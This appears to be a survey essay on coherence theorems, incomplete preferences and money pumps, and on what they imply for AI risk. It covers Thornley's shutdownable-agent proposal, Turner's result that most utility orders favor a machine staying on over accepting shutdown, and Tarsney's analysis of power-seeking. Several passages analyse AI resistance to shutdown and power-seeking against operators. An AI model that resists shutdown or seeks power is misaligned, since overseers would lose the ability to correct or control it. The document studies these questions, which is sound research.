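An agent's preferences can still have structure without completeness. In *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006), Nau removed completeness from a standard set of axioms and found that a set of expected utilities, rather than a single one, then represents the agent. Roughly, the agent prefers one option to another when every member of the set ranks it higher. For example, one member might assign 3 to the egg, 2 to the egg minus a dollar and 1 to the album, while another assigns them 2, 1 and 3. Both rank the egg above the egg minus a dollar, so the agent prefers the egg. But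 the first ranks the album below both versions of the egg and the second ranks it above both, so the agent has a gap between the album and each version.

### Trading A for B and then B for A-minus

Let A be the egg, A-minus the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. The agent owns A, and a trader offers to swap it for B. If the agent accepts, the trader will then offer to swap B for A-minus. The agent knows both offers in advance.

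| Choices | Result |
|---|---|
| Refuse the first swap | A |
| Accept the first, refuse the second | B |
| Accept both | A-minus |

The agent's preferences permit each swap on its own, but if it accepts both, it ends up with A-minus when it could have kept A, so it has pursued a dominated strategy. An agent indifferent between A and B would avoid this, because it would prefer B to A-minus and refuse the second swap.

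The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this example in 1997. Unlike in the cyclic money pump, the agent's preferences never require it to swap. Thornley proposes that an agent that has turned down an option should never later choose anything it considers worse than that option. An agent that has given up A will then refuse A-minus and keep B, which doesn't go against its preferences because it doesn't prefer A-minus to B.

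Thornley shows that the rule can't force an agent to act against its preferences in any other case if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent can take A now or move on to a choice between B and C. If B and C are both worse than A, it will foresee this and take A. The rule could force it to act against its preferences only by forbidding B, as worse than A, when the agent preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, so the agent would have taken A instead of moving on. The proof extends to larger sets of options.

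Thornley agreed to narrow the rule after a reader raised a case like this one. Suppose an agent turns down $50 for a coin flip between $200 and nothing, and wins nothing. If someone then offers it $49, the original rule requires it to refuse, because $49 is worse than the $50 it turned down. The narrower rule applies only when no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned the option down.

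The assumption that agents know what offers are coming is more troublesome. Thornley points out that completing one's preferences does not protect against surprises. Any agent might turn down A in the hope of something better and then find that only A-minus and something worse are available. But he wrote in the comments that he had become less convinced that foresight is a reasonable assumption when predicting advanced AI. His doubt concerned transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it may choose C, then pay a penny to upgrade to B and another to upgrade to A, losing two cents that it would have kept if it had foreseen the offers and chosen A at once. Thornley said there may therefore be reason to expect transitive preferences in advanced AI after all.

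The reader who had pressed him on this suggested a weaker coherence theorem, in which an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences would act as if it picked a utility function at random before a game and followed it throughout. Thornley said this roughly matched a theorem he knew of. If so, avoiding losses still constrains an agent's behavior a good deal, though less than having a single utility function does.

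### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends all four axioms as requirements of rationality. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), he accepts that the two-swap example is a poor way to exploit anyone, because the trader may simply end up exchanging B for A. He therefore constructs a sequence meant to compel the agent to pay. The agent again owns the egg, and accepting any offer ends the sequence.

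| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg, minus $1 | Goes to offer 2 |
| 2 | Egg, minus $2 | Goes to offer 3 |
| 3 | Album | Goes to offer 4 |
| 4 | Album, minus $1 | Keeps the egg for free |

The argument works backward from the last offer. At offer 4, the agent has a gap between its two options, so it might choose either. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave it worse off, with the album minus a dollar, and could not lead to anything it prefers to the album. Gustafsson holds that a rational agent takes precautions in this position, so it accepts the album. At offer 2, the agent is then choosing between the egg minus $2 and the album, and again it might choose either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave it with the egg minus $2 and could not lead to anything it prefers to the egg minus $1. It accepts as a precaution and pays a dollar for an egg it already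 owned.

The argument depends on the principle of precaution, which Gustafsson derives from the two-swap example. Accepting both swaps is irrational, and he argues that an irrational sequence must contain at least one irrational choice. He says it can't be the second swap, because A is no longer available by then and having given it up is a sunk cost. He concludes that the first swap is irrational, whatever the agent goes on to do, because the rationality of a choice can't depend on what actually happens later.

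The step that rules out the second swap uses a premise that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability: whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. Thornley's blocking rule violates this premise because it makes the choice between B and A-minus depend on A. An agent that follows the rule also escapes the four-offer sequence. If it reaches offer 4, it has turned down the album, so it won't accept the album minus $1. If it reaches offer 2, it has turned down the egg minus $1, so it won't accept the egg minus $2. Refusing offer 1 can then lead only to the free egg or the album, so the agent has no reason to pay.

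In one chapter, Gustafsson defends the premise against the proposal that agents can escape money pumps by sticking to plans. He argues that it is irrational to act against one's preference at the moment of choice, and that having adopted a plan is no reason to follow it. If agents have to revise their preferences to avoid exploitation, he counts this as evidence that the original preferences were irrational. The first argument doesn't apply to Thornley's rule, which only selects among options that the agent doesn't rank. The objection about sunk costs is harder to dismiss, because nothing about A-minus has changed and it is unclear why it should matter that the agent once could have had A.

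A theory of how people ought to choose should explain whether options they can no longer reach should affect their choices. But Thornley notes that forecasting that advanced AI systems will rank all their options requires the premise that they will in fact ignore the ones they can no longer reach. That is easy to doubt, since a system could keep a record of what it has turned down. And if losses push a system to change, it could avoid them by adopting a rule against choosing anything worse than an option it previously turned down, without having to rank everything.

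A reader of Thornley's post objected to the principle of precaution. If you have no preference between an apple and a banana, then under the principle you should take the banana rather than a choice between the apple and a slightly bruised banana, even if you would almost certainly choose the apple. This would make sense if the apple and the banana were exactly tied, because a small risk of ending up with the bruised banana can break a tie, but not if they are incomparable.

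The arguments in Gustafsson's book for transitivity, continuity and the full version of independence all assume completeness, and Thornley infers that they fail along with it. The book's arguments against cycles and for a weaker version of independence don't use completeness, so they are unaffected.

The money-pump argument for Continuity has a separate weakness. Gustafsson's example is someone who would like a second candy bar but won't accept any chance of sudden death, however small, to get it. Such a person will pay some fixed amount to remove even a one-in-a-trillion risk of death. The payment lowers their risk, so it isn't a sure loss, and Gustafsson calls this argument only almost a money pump.

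### Petersen's theorems

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen (2023) makes a formal case for incomplete preferences. He was replying to the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that agents with preferential gaps play dominated strategies. He doesn't set out to refute Gustafsson, but his proposal rejects the same premise.

Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent first looks ahead and finds the plans that its preferences currently permit. It then picks any of these that is not strictly worse than another plan that was open to it earlier. In the two-swap example, an agent holding B may keep B or swap it for A-minus. A-minus is worse than A, which was available earlier, so the agent keeps B.

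Petersen wants agents to be opportunistic as well as unexploitable. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences can't force it into a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences allow it to. An earlier proposal by Wentworth, in which an agent trades only for things it strictly prefers to what it holds, shows the difference. Such an agent avoids the loss in the two-swap example. But if the trader offers B for A and then A plus a dollar for B, the agent refuses the first swap, because it doesn't strictly prefer B to A, and misses the dollar. Under Petersen's rule, it would compare whole plans at the outset and discard the plan of keeping A.

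Petersen proves that agents following his rule are opportunistic in decision trees of any size. This also holds under uncertainty, provided the agent predicts its own later choices and reasons backward from them. The agent's preferences need not be transitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. He says Wentworth and Lorell reached the opposite conclusion because they assumed an agent that looks only one step ahead and abandons its default option only for something it prefers.

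These proofs and Thornley's argument together show that an agent can avoid every sure loss without having complete preferences over the outcomes in question. Step 1 is therefore false as a claim about what is logically possible. Such an agent might still behave so much like a utility maximizer that the difference does not matter in practice.

### Whether the agent comes to act as if its preferences were complete

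Charlie Steiner, commenting on Thornley's post, thought that an agent that acts consistently with its past choices would appear to an observer to have a complete ranking, even if its preferences have gaps. This would be especially true if the agent had already faced most of the options people might offer it.

Thornley conceded that once the agent has chosen A over B, it must act as if it prefers A to B-minus, but maintained that it can still lack a preference between A and B, or between A and a slightly improved B. He also accepted that an agent with a long and varied enough record of choices would have to behave like one with complete preferences, but said this might take a very long time or never happen.

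Petersen calls the worry "trammelling" and gives a more optimistic answer. He says that when the agent knows its decision tree, one has to distinguish what it chooses from what its preferences require. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water might set off toward one at random. If it walks toward the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule hasn't acquired a preference for hay.

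An example from his discussion with readers shows that the gap can change what we predict an agent will do. Suppose an agent has gaps between all A-type and B-type options. If it is offered A, A-plus and B, it will choose A-plus or B, which an observer could explain as indifference between those two. But an agent that was indifferent between them would have to prefer B-plus to A-plus, so it would always choose B-plus when offered A-plus, B and B-plus. The agent with gaps may still choose A-plus, so no single complete ranking fits its behavior in both cases.

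Petersen also proves results for agents that discover further choices they had not foreseen. If the new choices involve no new options, the agent's freedom to choose arbitrarily doesn't shrink. If new options appear, it can shrink, but not below a certain limit. Suppose the options fall into classes, where the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes. Assuming transitivity and no chance events, the agent will always have at least as many options to choose among arbitrarily as there are classes. For instance, if there are three kinds of good that it can't compare, it can still choose the best available example of each kind. Unlike these results, his answer for known decision trees is a conceptual argument, and he says readers should judge it as such.

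Wentworth was not persuaded. He agreed that the agent may choose its plan freely, but argued that it then behaves as though it had complete preferences that favor the plan. On his reading, Petersen's rule only makes the agent complete its preferences at the start instead of later.

The disagreement matters in practice because Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to build AI systems that people can switch off. An agent with complete preferences over possible futures would prefer some futures to others that differ in when it shuts down, which gives it a reason to interfere with the off switch. Thornley proposes creating gaps between futures with different shutdown times, so that the agent doesn't mind shifting probability from one to another. Wentworth feared that such an agent would decide at the start whether its button gets pressed and then defend that decision against its operators.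 Another reader imagined an agent that holds A and can reach A-plus only through B. If it accepts B, which it doesn't prefer to A, in order to reach A-plus, it might also switch between "button pressed" and "button not pressed" when doing so leads to something it prefers.

Petersen replied that his rule lets the agent finish with either A-plus or B, so it has no reason to shift probability from one to the other. He agreed that gaps alone are not enough to make an agent accept shutdown and that the proposal includes further conditions, but he had not yet worked out how an agent that met all of them would behave. His theorems don't settle what Wentworth said was the crux for him, which is whether the gap shows up in behavior, in the sense that the agent never spends resources to change whether the button gets pressed.

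Thornley set out the proposal at length in *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* (2024). *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024) and *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) continued work on the idea.

### Objections to Thornley's conclusion

Many readers objected to the title of Thornley's post. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called it "straightforwardly wrong". He uses "coherence theorem" loosely for any result showing that agents following certain principles have a certain property, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem obviously qualifies. He compared the post to one claiming that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because the known ones depend on assumptions. Arbital's definition is also broader than Thornley's, since a theorem only has to show that an agent must be consistent in some way or suffer some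 penalty.

Thornley answered that people may use the term "coherence theorem" however they like. If it covers the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, then coherence theorems exist but don't support step 1. If it covers only results that would support step 1, then there are none. He is right about the argument, though a less sweeping title would have prevented much of the dispute.

Habryka also doubted that anyone had meant the strong claim. An extremely powerful AI could satisfy every axiom except in one trivial case that never comes up. No utility function would describe it exactly, but this would hardly matter. Another reader said that an agent with a single gap differs only slightly from a utility maximizer. Thornley replied that an agent can have any number of gaps and still avoid dominated strategies, and that one with many gaps may behave quite differently from a maximizer.

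Habryka nevertheless thought it reasonable to expect complete preferences from a capable system, and challenged Thornley to describe an intelligent, powerful and economically useful system without them. Someone else suggested three. One doesn't rank all its options because that would take too much computation, another has learned to imitate human values, which are themselves incomplete, and the third takes a default action whenever a situation is unlike anything in its training. A reader argued for completeness on the grounds that an advanced AI faced with an important choice would work out which option was more valuable instead of leaving them unranked. Gustafsson answers the worry about computation by pointing out that a calculator stores only a method for adding numbers, not the sum of every pair, and that completeness likewise requires only a method for ranking options when the need arises.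 This shows that a machine could have complete preferences, but doesn't give it a reason to prefer a method that always produces a ranking to one that sometimes doesn't.

Yudkowsky answered the challenge in the comments on Thornley's post. He wrote that whenever an agent couldn't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, and the agent would have no grounds to object. That would give him completeness, so he could apply the complete class theorem and get a genuine coherence theorem. Thornley replied that an agent following the blocking rule would refuse such swaps. Yudkowsky then said that a rock can't be dominated either, because it has no preferences, and asked for an example of something powerful that steers the future and is neither coherent nor dominated. Thornley described an agent "as powerful and future-steering as you like" with gaps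 among A, A-minus and B. Yudkowsky asked what such an agent would do in particular situations, and added that passing up free money also counts as being dominated. Other readers asked him how the agent in the post was dominated, and he did not reply. Petersen's results, published later that year, address the point about free money.

The blocking rule may have drawbacks of its own. One reader urged Thornley to count the memory it uses and to ask whether the agent could do better by using that memory for something else. The same reader expected Thornley's proofs to hold for an agent on its own, or among others that respect its property, but to fail where adversaries control the available options, because the agent can't refuse an outcome they force on it.

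A more modest defense of the theorems is that they are suggestive but not conclusive. One reader accepted that advanced systems need not be utility maximizers, but still thought that maximizers are a simple and natural subset of all possible agents. On this view, anyone who tries to build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding very precisely how agents work, will probably get something close to a maximizer. Thornley said that this "could well be right". He mainly wanted to dispute the idea that a powerful agent that starts with incomplete preferences will later become a maximizer because money pumps give it a reason to.

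## What follows when assumptions about goals and resources are added

An advanced AI might be an expected utility maximizer even if no theorem implies that it must be. Shah's construction implies that knowing this would not be enough to predict the AI's behavior, since a robot that only twitches also maximizes some utility function. Shah and his critics agree that predictions become possible once someone specifies what the utility function is about, but they disagree about whether specifying it adds an assumption to the argument.

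Shah wrote in later discussions that a coherence argument has to be combined with another assumption, such as that there is a resource the agent doesn't value for its own sake. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* includes a version of the money pump in which a customer swaps pizza toppings until they are back to the first one, and loses a penny. One participant in the debate pointed out that the customer might not care about pizza, but love making the waiter run back and forth.

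Another researcher objected that Shah had not found an extra assumption, because what the agent is coherent over is already part of any coherence argument. Shah replied that they were mostly debating the word "assumption". In his sketch of the argument for AI risk, some unstated premise implies that the AI maximizes expected utility over states of the world, which in turn implies that it pursues instrumental goals. Nothing is missing if one starts from the claim about expected utility. But Shah wants an argument which concludes that there is a real chance of people building an AI that causes a catastrophe, so for him the unstated premise is the part that needs defending.

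Yudkowsky is fairly open about his premise in his essay. In the hospital example, he supposes that the administrator doesn't care about money, and notes that the theorem requires this. In a footnote, he adds that the pizza example assumes a customer who would rather have more money. Shah was complaining about less careful versions of the argument. He said that one talk relied on an assumption about resources without acknowledging it, and that this often misleads people, including himself, into thinking that AI risk follows from very simple axioms.

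### Reading the theorems as results about waste

The fullest defense of the essay came from John Wentworth, who had challenged Shah with the example of the bacterium. In a review of the essay, he complained that people who have heard only of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem think the debate is about that, although Yudkowsky never mentions it. Wentworth meant results such as the complete class theorem, which derive the agent's probabilities instead of taking them as given. Roughly, he claimed that any system either acts like an expected utility maximizer under some set of probabilities or wastes resources, meaning that it could have had more of one resource without having less of any other.

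Thornley quotes this claim among those he disputes, and his objection about options that an agent doesn't rank applies to it. Even so, the resource-based reading answers the charge that coherence is vacuous. Money can be used to measure preferences because more of it is better, other things being equal, and because amounts of it add up. An agent that pays to get from Y to X must prefer X, so an observer can infer its preferences from its spending. Therefore, the agent that pays $3 to end up with A again has no utility function over A, B and C alone, unless it sees no advantage in having more money.

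An example shows what waste means here. An administrator has $200,000 for each of two clinics and can spend it on children or older patients. At the city clinic, every $100,000 saves 6 children or 3 older patients. At the rural clinic, the same amount saves 2 children or 4 older patients.

| Plan | City clinic | Rural clinic | Children saved | Older patients saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | $100,000 on each group | $100,000 on each group | 8 | 7 |
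| Specialized | $200,000 on children | $200,000 on older patients | 12 | 8 |

The specialized plan saves more people in both groups for the same money. The even split also implies contradictory values. At the city clinic, the administrator gives up 6 children to save 3 older patients, which makes sense only if an older patient counts for at least two children. At the rural clinic, the administrator gives up 4 older patients to save 2 children, so an older patient can count for at most half a child. The specialized plan fits any value between half a child and two children, so avoiding waste doesn't determine how much an older patient should count. Yudkowsky extends the point to any number of goods. If no set of relative values fits an agent's trades, some rearrangement would have given it more of at least one good and no less of any other.

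This example involves no trader or money pump, but it assumes that saving a child in the city is the same outcome as saving a child in the country. If the administrator also wants each clinic to serve both groups, there are four totals to compare instead of two. The even split is then no longer wasteful, because it saves 3 older patients in the city and 2 children in the country whom the specialized plan does not save.

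Wentworth's review also lists problems with the theorems. One is that an idealized financial market never wastes resources, yet in general no single utility function describes it. He argues that the theorems miss this case because they implicitly assume that a system has no relevant internal state, such as the distribution of wealth among a market's traders.

A more serious problem for the argument about AI is that someone has to show there are resources the agent wants. Wentworth thinks that instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to favor the same means, is a strong reason to expect this of any agent with a large effect on the world. He adds that this reason is not part of the theorems and that spelling it out takes some highly nontrivial steps. But wanting resources was supposed to be a conclusion of the coherence argument, in step 4. If it has to be a premise, coherence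 can't be the reason to believe it.

Wentworth wants to derive what counts as a resource from facts about the world. In a real-time strategy game, players constantly create and destroy units and buildings, but over long periods only a few resource counts matter to the rest of the map. Agents that want to control anything far away will therefore compete for those resources, whatever they plan to do with them. This argument is still a sketch rather than a theorem. What counts as a resource also depends on the surroundings, since money is useless to someone alone in Alpha Centauri.

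### A theorem about final states

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) models an agent without using money or trades. The current state of the world and the agent's action fully determine the next state, and only the final state has any value. If every final state is equally good, the values are trivial and any policy is optimal. The theorem identifies the policies that are optimal only for trivial values.

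Suppose a robot can reach any of three rooms in one step, and its policy is to stay where it is. From room 1 it could have gone to room 2 or room 3, so if the policy is optimal, room 1 must be at least as good as either. The same goes for rooms 2 and 3. All three must then be equally good, so the policy is optimal only for a robot that has no preference among the rooms.

The proof extends this reasoning to longer journeys:

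- The value of being in a state before the end is the value of the best final state that the agent can reach from it.
- Suppose that at some moment the policy picks A over B from one state and B over A from another. If the policy is optimal, A and B must have equal value.
- Following the policy from A and from B leads to two final states, which must then be equally good as well.
- These equalities can link up. If they connect all the final states, only trivial values remain.
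- If they don't, the final states fall into groups of equals. The policy's choices between groups never run in a circle, so one can rank the groups and use the ranks as values. The policy is optimal for those values.

The theorem rules out less than the example might suggest. With three rooms and one step left, there are 27 policies, because the robot can pick any of three destinations from each of three starting rooms. The theorem rules out the 6 that lead to a different room from each starting room. Each of the other 21 leaves at least one room unused, so it is optimal if the unused rooms are bad and the rest are equally good. With ten rooms, the theorem rules out fewer than 4 policies in 10,000. In the three-room case, assuming that the robot is never indifferent between rooms rules out 18 more policies, three times as many as the theorem does, and leaves only the 3 that always head for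 the same room.

Wentworth and Lorell say their argument depends on the absence of rewards along the way. If one may attach any reward to earlier steps, every policy is optimal for some nontrivial values, as in Shah's construction. They compare this to an electric field. With the right arrangement of charges, any field is possible, but in a vacuum, away from the charges, physics limits what the field can look like. In the same way, coherence constrains how an agent acts in situations that it doesn't care about directly. They conclude that coherence is informative about agents pursuing distant objectives, and that an incoherent system, if it is maximizing anything, must be pursuing mostly short-range ones. Wentworth had similarly argued in *Coherence of caches and agents* that the values an agent assigns to states stop being arbitrary once only long-term utility counts.

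The theorem involves no money pumps, so it avoids the common complaint that nobody will go around money-pumping AI systems. It can also be adapted to meet another common complaint, that real agents are never perfectly optimal. If an agent comes within some small margin of the best achievable value, contradictory choices between A and B show that A and B have nearly equal values instead of exactly equal ones. Uncertainty is harder to accommodate, because the proof fails if the agent can't tell which state it is in, and the theorem doesn't derive any probabilities.

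One reader of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* agreed that a maximizer from this restricted set is much more likely to be frightening, but asked why people building a superintelligence would end up with one. A reviewer of the same post thought it relied only on the weak assumption that an agent tries not to undermine its own goals, but added that what counts as doing so depends on those goals and the agent's environment. This leaves the reader's question open. A commenter on *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* suggested stating the premise outright, by predicting that AI systems will care about what happens in the future rather than that they will act somewhat like expected utility maximizers.

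### What most coherent preferences favor

In 2021, the AI researcher Alex Turner asked what an agent with coherent but unknown preferences would probably do. He showed that his earlier theorems on power-seeking, which covered utility functions, apply equally to preferences that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

Suppose a machine can accept shutdown, which leads to outcome S, or stay on and choose between outcomes X and Y. Its utilities for the three outcomes are 10, 4 and 0 in some order. S has the highest utility in two of the six possible orders. In the other four, the machine does best by staying on. If staying on gave it a choice among nine outcomes instead of two, and all ten utilities were different, S would be best in a tenth of the orders.

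Turner proved that relabeling the outcomes in a coherent set of preferences relabels the utility function in the same way. The six utility functions therefore match six sets of preferences over lotteries one to one, and two thirds of each group favor staying on. He concluded that in such settings coherence is evidence that an agent prefers to stay alive and keep its options open. One researcher welcomed the result as a possible formal test for goal-directedness, which people had previously discussed only informally.

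The result requires that staying on lead to more outcomes than shutting down, and that outcomes be something like states of the world. If outcomes are instead full histories of actions and observations, the tendency disappears, and Turner says that we can then infer nothing from coherence about what to expect. This is because shutting down leads to as many histories as staying on if histories keep recording the agent's actions after shutdown, even though those actions no longer have any effect.

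Turning these proportions into a forecast also requires assuming that the relabelings are about equally likely. But developers don't choose a machine's goals by picking a relabeling at random, so the two thirds in the example is not the probability that a real machine would resist shutdown.

### Power as a goal for agents with random utilities

The philosopher Tarsney (2025) gives a more general treatment in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Tarsney assumes from the start that the agent maximizes expected utility, but calls this a substantive assumption and is skeptical of the argument that optimization will remove any agent that does not maximize expected utility. The agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events with at least three possible outcomes. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney treats its utility function as random. The distribution favors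 no outcome in advance, gives nonzero probability to every range of utilities, and gives zero probability to the agent valuing all outcomes equally.

Tarsney measures power by the set of lotteries over outcomes that an agent can bring about, and compares pairs of options in four ways.

| How the lotteries under option 1 compare with those under option 2 | What an agent with random utilities does |
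|---|---|
| They include all of option 2's and more | Is more likely to choose option 1 |
| They extend beyond option 2's in every direction | Is almost certain to choose option 1 |
| They include a relabeled copy of option 2's and more | Is at least as likely to choose option 1 |
| They extend beyond a relabeled copy of option 2's in every direction | Is more likely to choose option 1 |

The first result holds because an agent with additional lotteries can still do everything it could have done without them, and for some utility functions one of the additional lotteries is better. This applies to survival, with a little idealization, because a surviving agent could get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. It also applies to free information, which the agent can always ignore. In the second case, the agent will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach the more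 powerful position.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so the two simpler comparisons in the table rarely apply. Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what these agents will tend to choose. To see why, suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option 1 lets the agent eliminate one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Option 2 lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each.

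| Agent | Expected utility of option 1 | Expected utility of option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Tarsney's assumptions allow a population made up almost entirely of either kind, so a forecaster who knows nothing else about the agents can't predict which option they will tend to choose.

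Tarsney concludes that the claim about power "contains at least an element of truth" but may have limited predictive value. It would be most useful for predicting the behavior of an AI with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would tempt most expected utility maximizers, unless they already had very good prospects without it or would lose a great deal by seeking it. The claim would be much less useful for predicting the behavior of AI systems in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people have many rivals and pursuing power is risky.

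An agent can want power without wanting to take it from others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would go along with anyone's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, and leaves open whether they will predictably include values that discourage power-seeking.

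Other philosophers are less sympathetic. J. Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney was answering, also studied agents with randomly selected desires. He found that they tend to leave less to chance, preserve their desires and prefer choices that allow more choices later, but showed no bias toward the other means that people usually list. He thought these tendencies at best weakly support the prediction of catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the existing power-seeking theorems don't establish a version of instrumental convergence strong enough for the argument that AI threatens humanity's survival. Tarsney's results fit that assessment, because an agent that tends to accept extra options when it gives up nothing for them might still be unwilling to disempower people to get them.

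### How much the theorems contribute

We can estimate what coherence adds to these predictions by dropping it and keeping the other assumptions. An administrator who wants to save lives has a reason to want a bigger budget if more money would save more lives, even if she splits it wastefully. Turner's machine only needs a first choice among S, X and Y. Even if its preferences violated independence and continuity and didn't rank the other two outcomes, staying on would still be best in two thirds of the cases.

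The prediction that a machine will seek resources or resist shutdown therefore comes almost entirely from assumptions about its goals and surroundings. Coherence plays a larger role in the toy theorem, where some policies are incoherent if only the final state matters. Without that assumption, all 27 of the robot's policies are coherent. Coherence also affects how dangerous a machine would be if the assumptions about its goals were true, since an agent that doesn't waste resources can achieve more of what it wants.

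Observing a machine's behavior may not be enough to supply the missing assumptions because, as Levine notes, the same behavior is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. One defender of Yudkowsky, who admits to having once misread the coherence essays as proving more about AI risk than they do, starts from what people want machines to do. The defender argues that an advanced AI has to be useful on certain tasks and able to overcome a very wide range of obstacles, which narrows down what its goals can be about. After this step, the defender uses coherence arguments to justify describing the machine with probabilities and utilities. On this account, the prediction of dangerous goals depends on what it takes to make a machine useful and general, which is a claim about how people build and train AI.

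## Whether training and competition push AI systems toward coherence

Step 2 of the coherence argument is that very capable AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies. For this to be true, something other than a theorem has to make the systems consistent, because a system that keeps paying to end up with what it already had will go on doing so until something changes it. Grace listed three possible causes: the system might reform itself, its makers might select more consistent designs, or consistent systems might beat inconsistent ones in competition. She worked out only the first in detail and expected the other two to be similar.

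### A push that rules nothing out

Grace accepts Shah's point that knowing a system is coherent rules out no behavior, but she thinks coherence can still be relevant to predictions. Learning that a stranger lives in Oslo doesn't rule out any native language, but it makes Norwegian much more likely. Similarly, a push toward coherence could make some behaviors more common than others.

Grace argues that coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs a system really has, which an observer can easily get wrong. This is her answer to the objection that every behavior is already coherent, so training and competition can't make systems more coherent. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying the time together. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still,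 but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

Her example of a machine is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, $1 more than at the start, and can't attend the morning classes. If the assistant wants the user to have a good membership and more money, but weighs these differently in each comparison, it is wasting something it wants and so has a reason to change. An observer could instead say that the assistant simply likes accepting offers, in which case the trades waste nothing it wants.

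Grace also expects such changes to leave a system similar to the old one. Suppose a system is indifferent about trading a red ball for any number of blue balls from 10 to 15. It may buy a red ball for 15 blue ones and sell it for 10, losing five. She thinks reform is more likely to leave it valuing a red ball at exactly 12 blue ones than wanting to ride a dolphin, or wanting one particular sequence of trades for its own sake. The reformed system wastes less, so it pursues its aims more forcefully. A company that rotates among three chief executives with different plans wastes effort much as the unreformed system does, even if none of them tries to thwart the others.

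This part of the argument depends on the preferences the system starts with. A system that values a red ball at 15 blue ones on Tuesdays and 10 on other days is already coherent, so it has no internal reason to change. Grace thinks AI systems with anything like preferences will probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks. If so, becoming more coherent would rarely turn them into anything like Shah's twitching robot.

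She doesn't claim to know how strong the push is. AI Impacts gives four conditions that something like self-reform would have to meet:

- The system can detect the inconsistency, which may involve many preferences that it can't easily inspect.
- The realistic losses are large enough to make the problem a priority.
- The system treats the losses as a reason to become consistent.
- It is able to change its own preferences.

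The third condition is less trivial than it looks. If an agent values an apple at exactly $1 and also at exactly $2, its own valuations imply that it is indifferent between $1 and $2. It could conclude that it should settle on one price, or that losing a dollar doesn't matter. Grace grants that an incoherent creature may have no clear reason of its own to become coherent, though she guesses that such creatures often want to.

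People still make the inconsistent choices that Allais described, so the pressure on humans to become coherent can't have been very strong. Grace warns against assuming the same of machines, which have done in decades things that took humans far longer through biological and cultural evolution. Other pressures may also have made people less consistent, since hypocrisy can benefit a social animal.

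### Ngo's reply and Shah's reply

Ngo responded that a stronger argument about probabilities would still not explain what it means for a real system to be a coherent maximizer of expected utility, which he thinks nobody has done. Grace moves the question from behavior to internal preferences, but she suggests that a preference is a tendency to favor certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. That tendency is again a fact about behavior, so Ngo thinks Shah's objection still applies. He says he doesn't understand the claim that systems with weak goals have a reason to become maximizers, and doubts that anyone else does, though he doesn't consider it false.

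Ngo compares utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when they reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always good. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but this doesn't mean that they have health points. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that if theorems showed that doctors should use health points to decide whom to treat first, that would be a great advance in medicine. Ngo agreed that the concept could help with such decisions, but argued that an engineer who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about cells or metabolism. He thinks people make a similar mistake when they use utilities to reason about the design of AI.

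The example of the couples in the cars shows that an internal conflict can be real without affecting current behavior. But we can recognize that conflict because we already know what it is for a person to want to swim in the sea. A neural network has no labels identifying the parts in conflict, so Ngo's objection is harder to answer for machines than for couples.

Shah conceded more in his reply. He thought the argument works if a system cares about things and those things are fairly simple, but he objected that this assumes goals from the start. Grace proposed distinguishing between weakly and strongly having goals. A system weakly has goals if it has some drive toward something, at least sometimes, and strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Coherence might explain how a system gets from weak goals to strong ones. The case for risk from any superintelligent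 machine also needs a reason to think that intelligence brings weak goals, and Shah found that step less convincing. Grace largely agreed. She thought the push toward coherence probably doesn't exist for systems without any goals, and that it might remain weak until a system was already close to being a maximizer.

In 2021, Shah doubted that the language model GPT-3 cared about anything, and thought a superintelligent expert system might not either. On balance, he still found it reasonable to assume that a superintelligent AI would care about things.

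Part of this dispute matters less now that developers train AI agents to complete long tasks. These agents plausibly have weak goals because people wanted them to. It is still unclear whether anything turns such goals into a consistent ranking of outcomes across all the situations a system encounters.

### Self-modification

A system that redesigns itself judges the changes by its current preferences. It will remove the conflicts among those preferences that it detects and prefers to resolve, but these may be a small share of the total.

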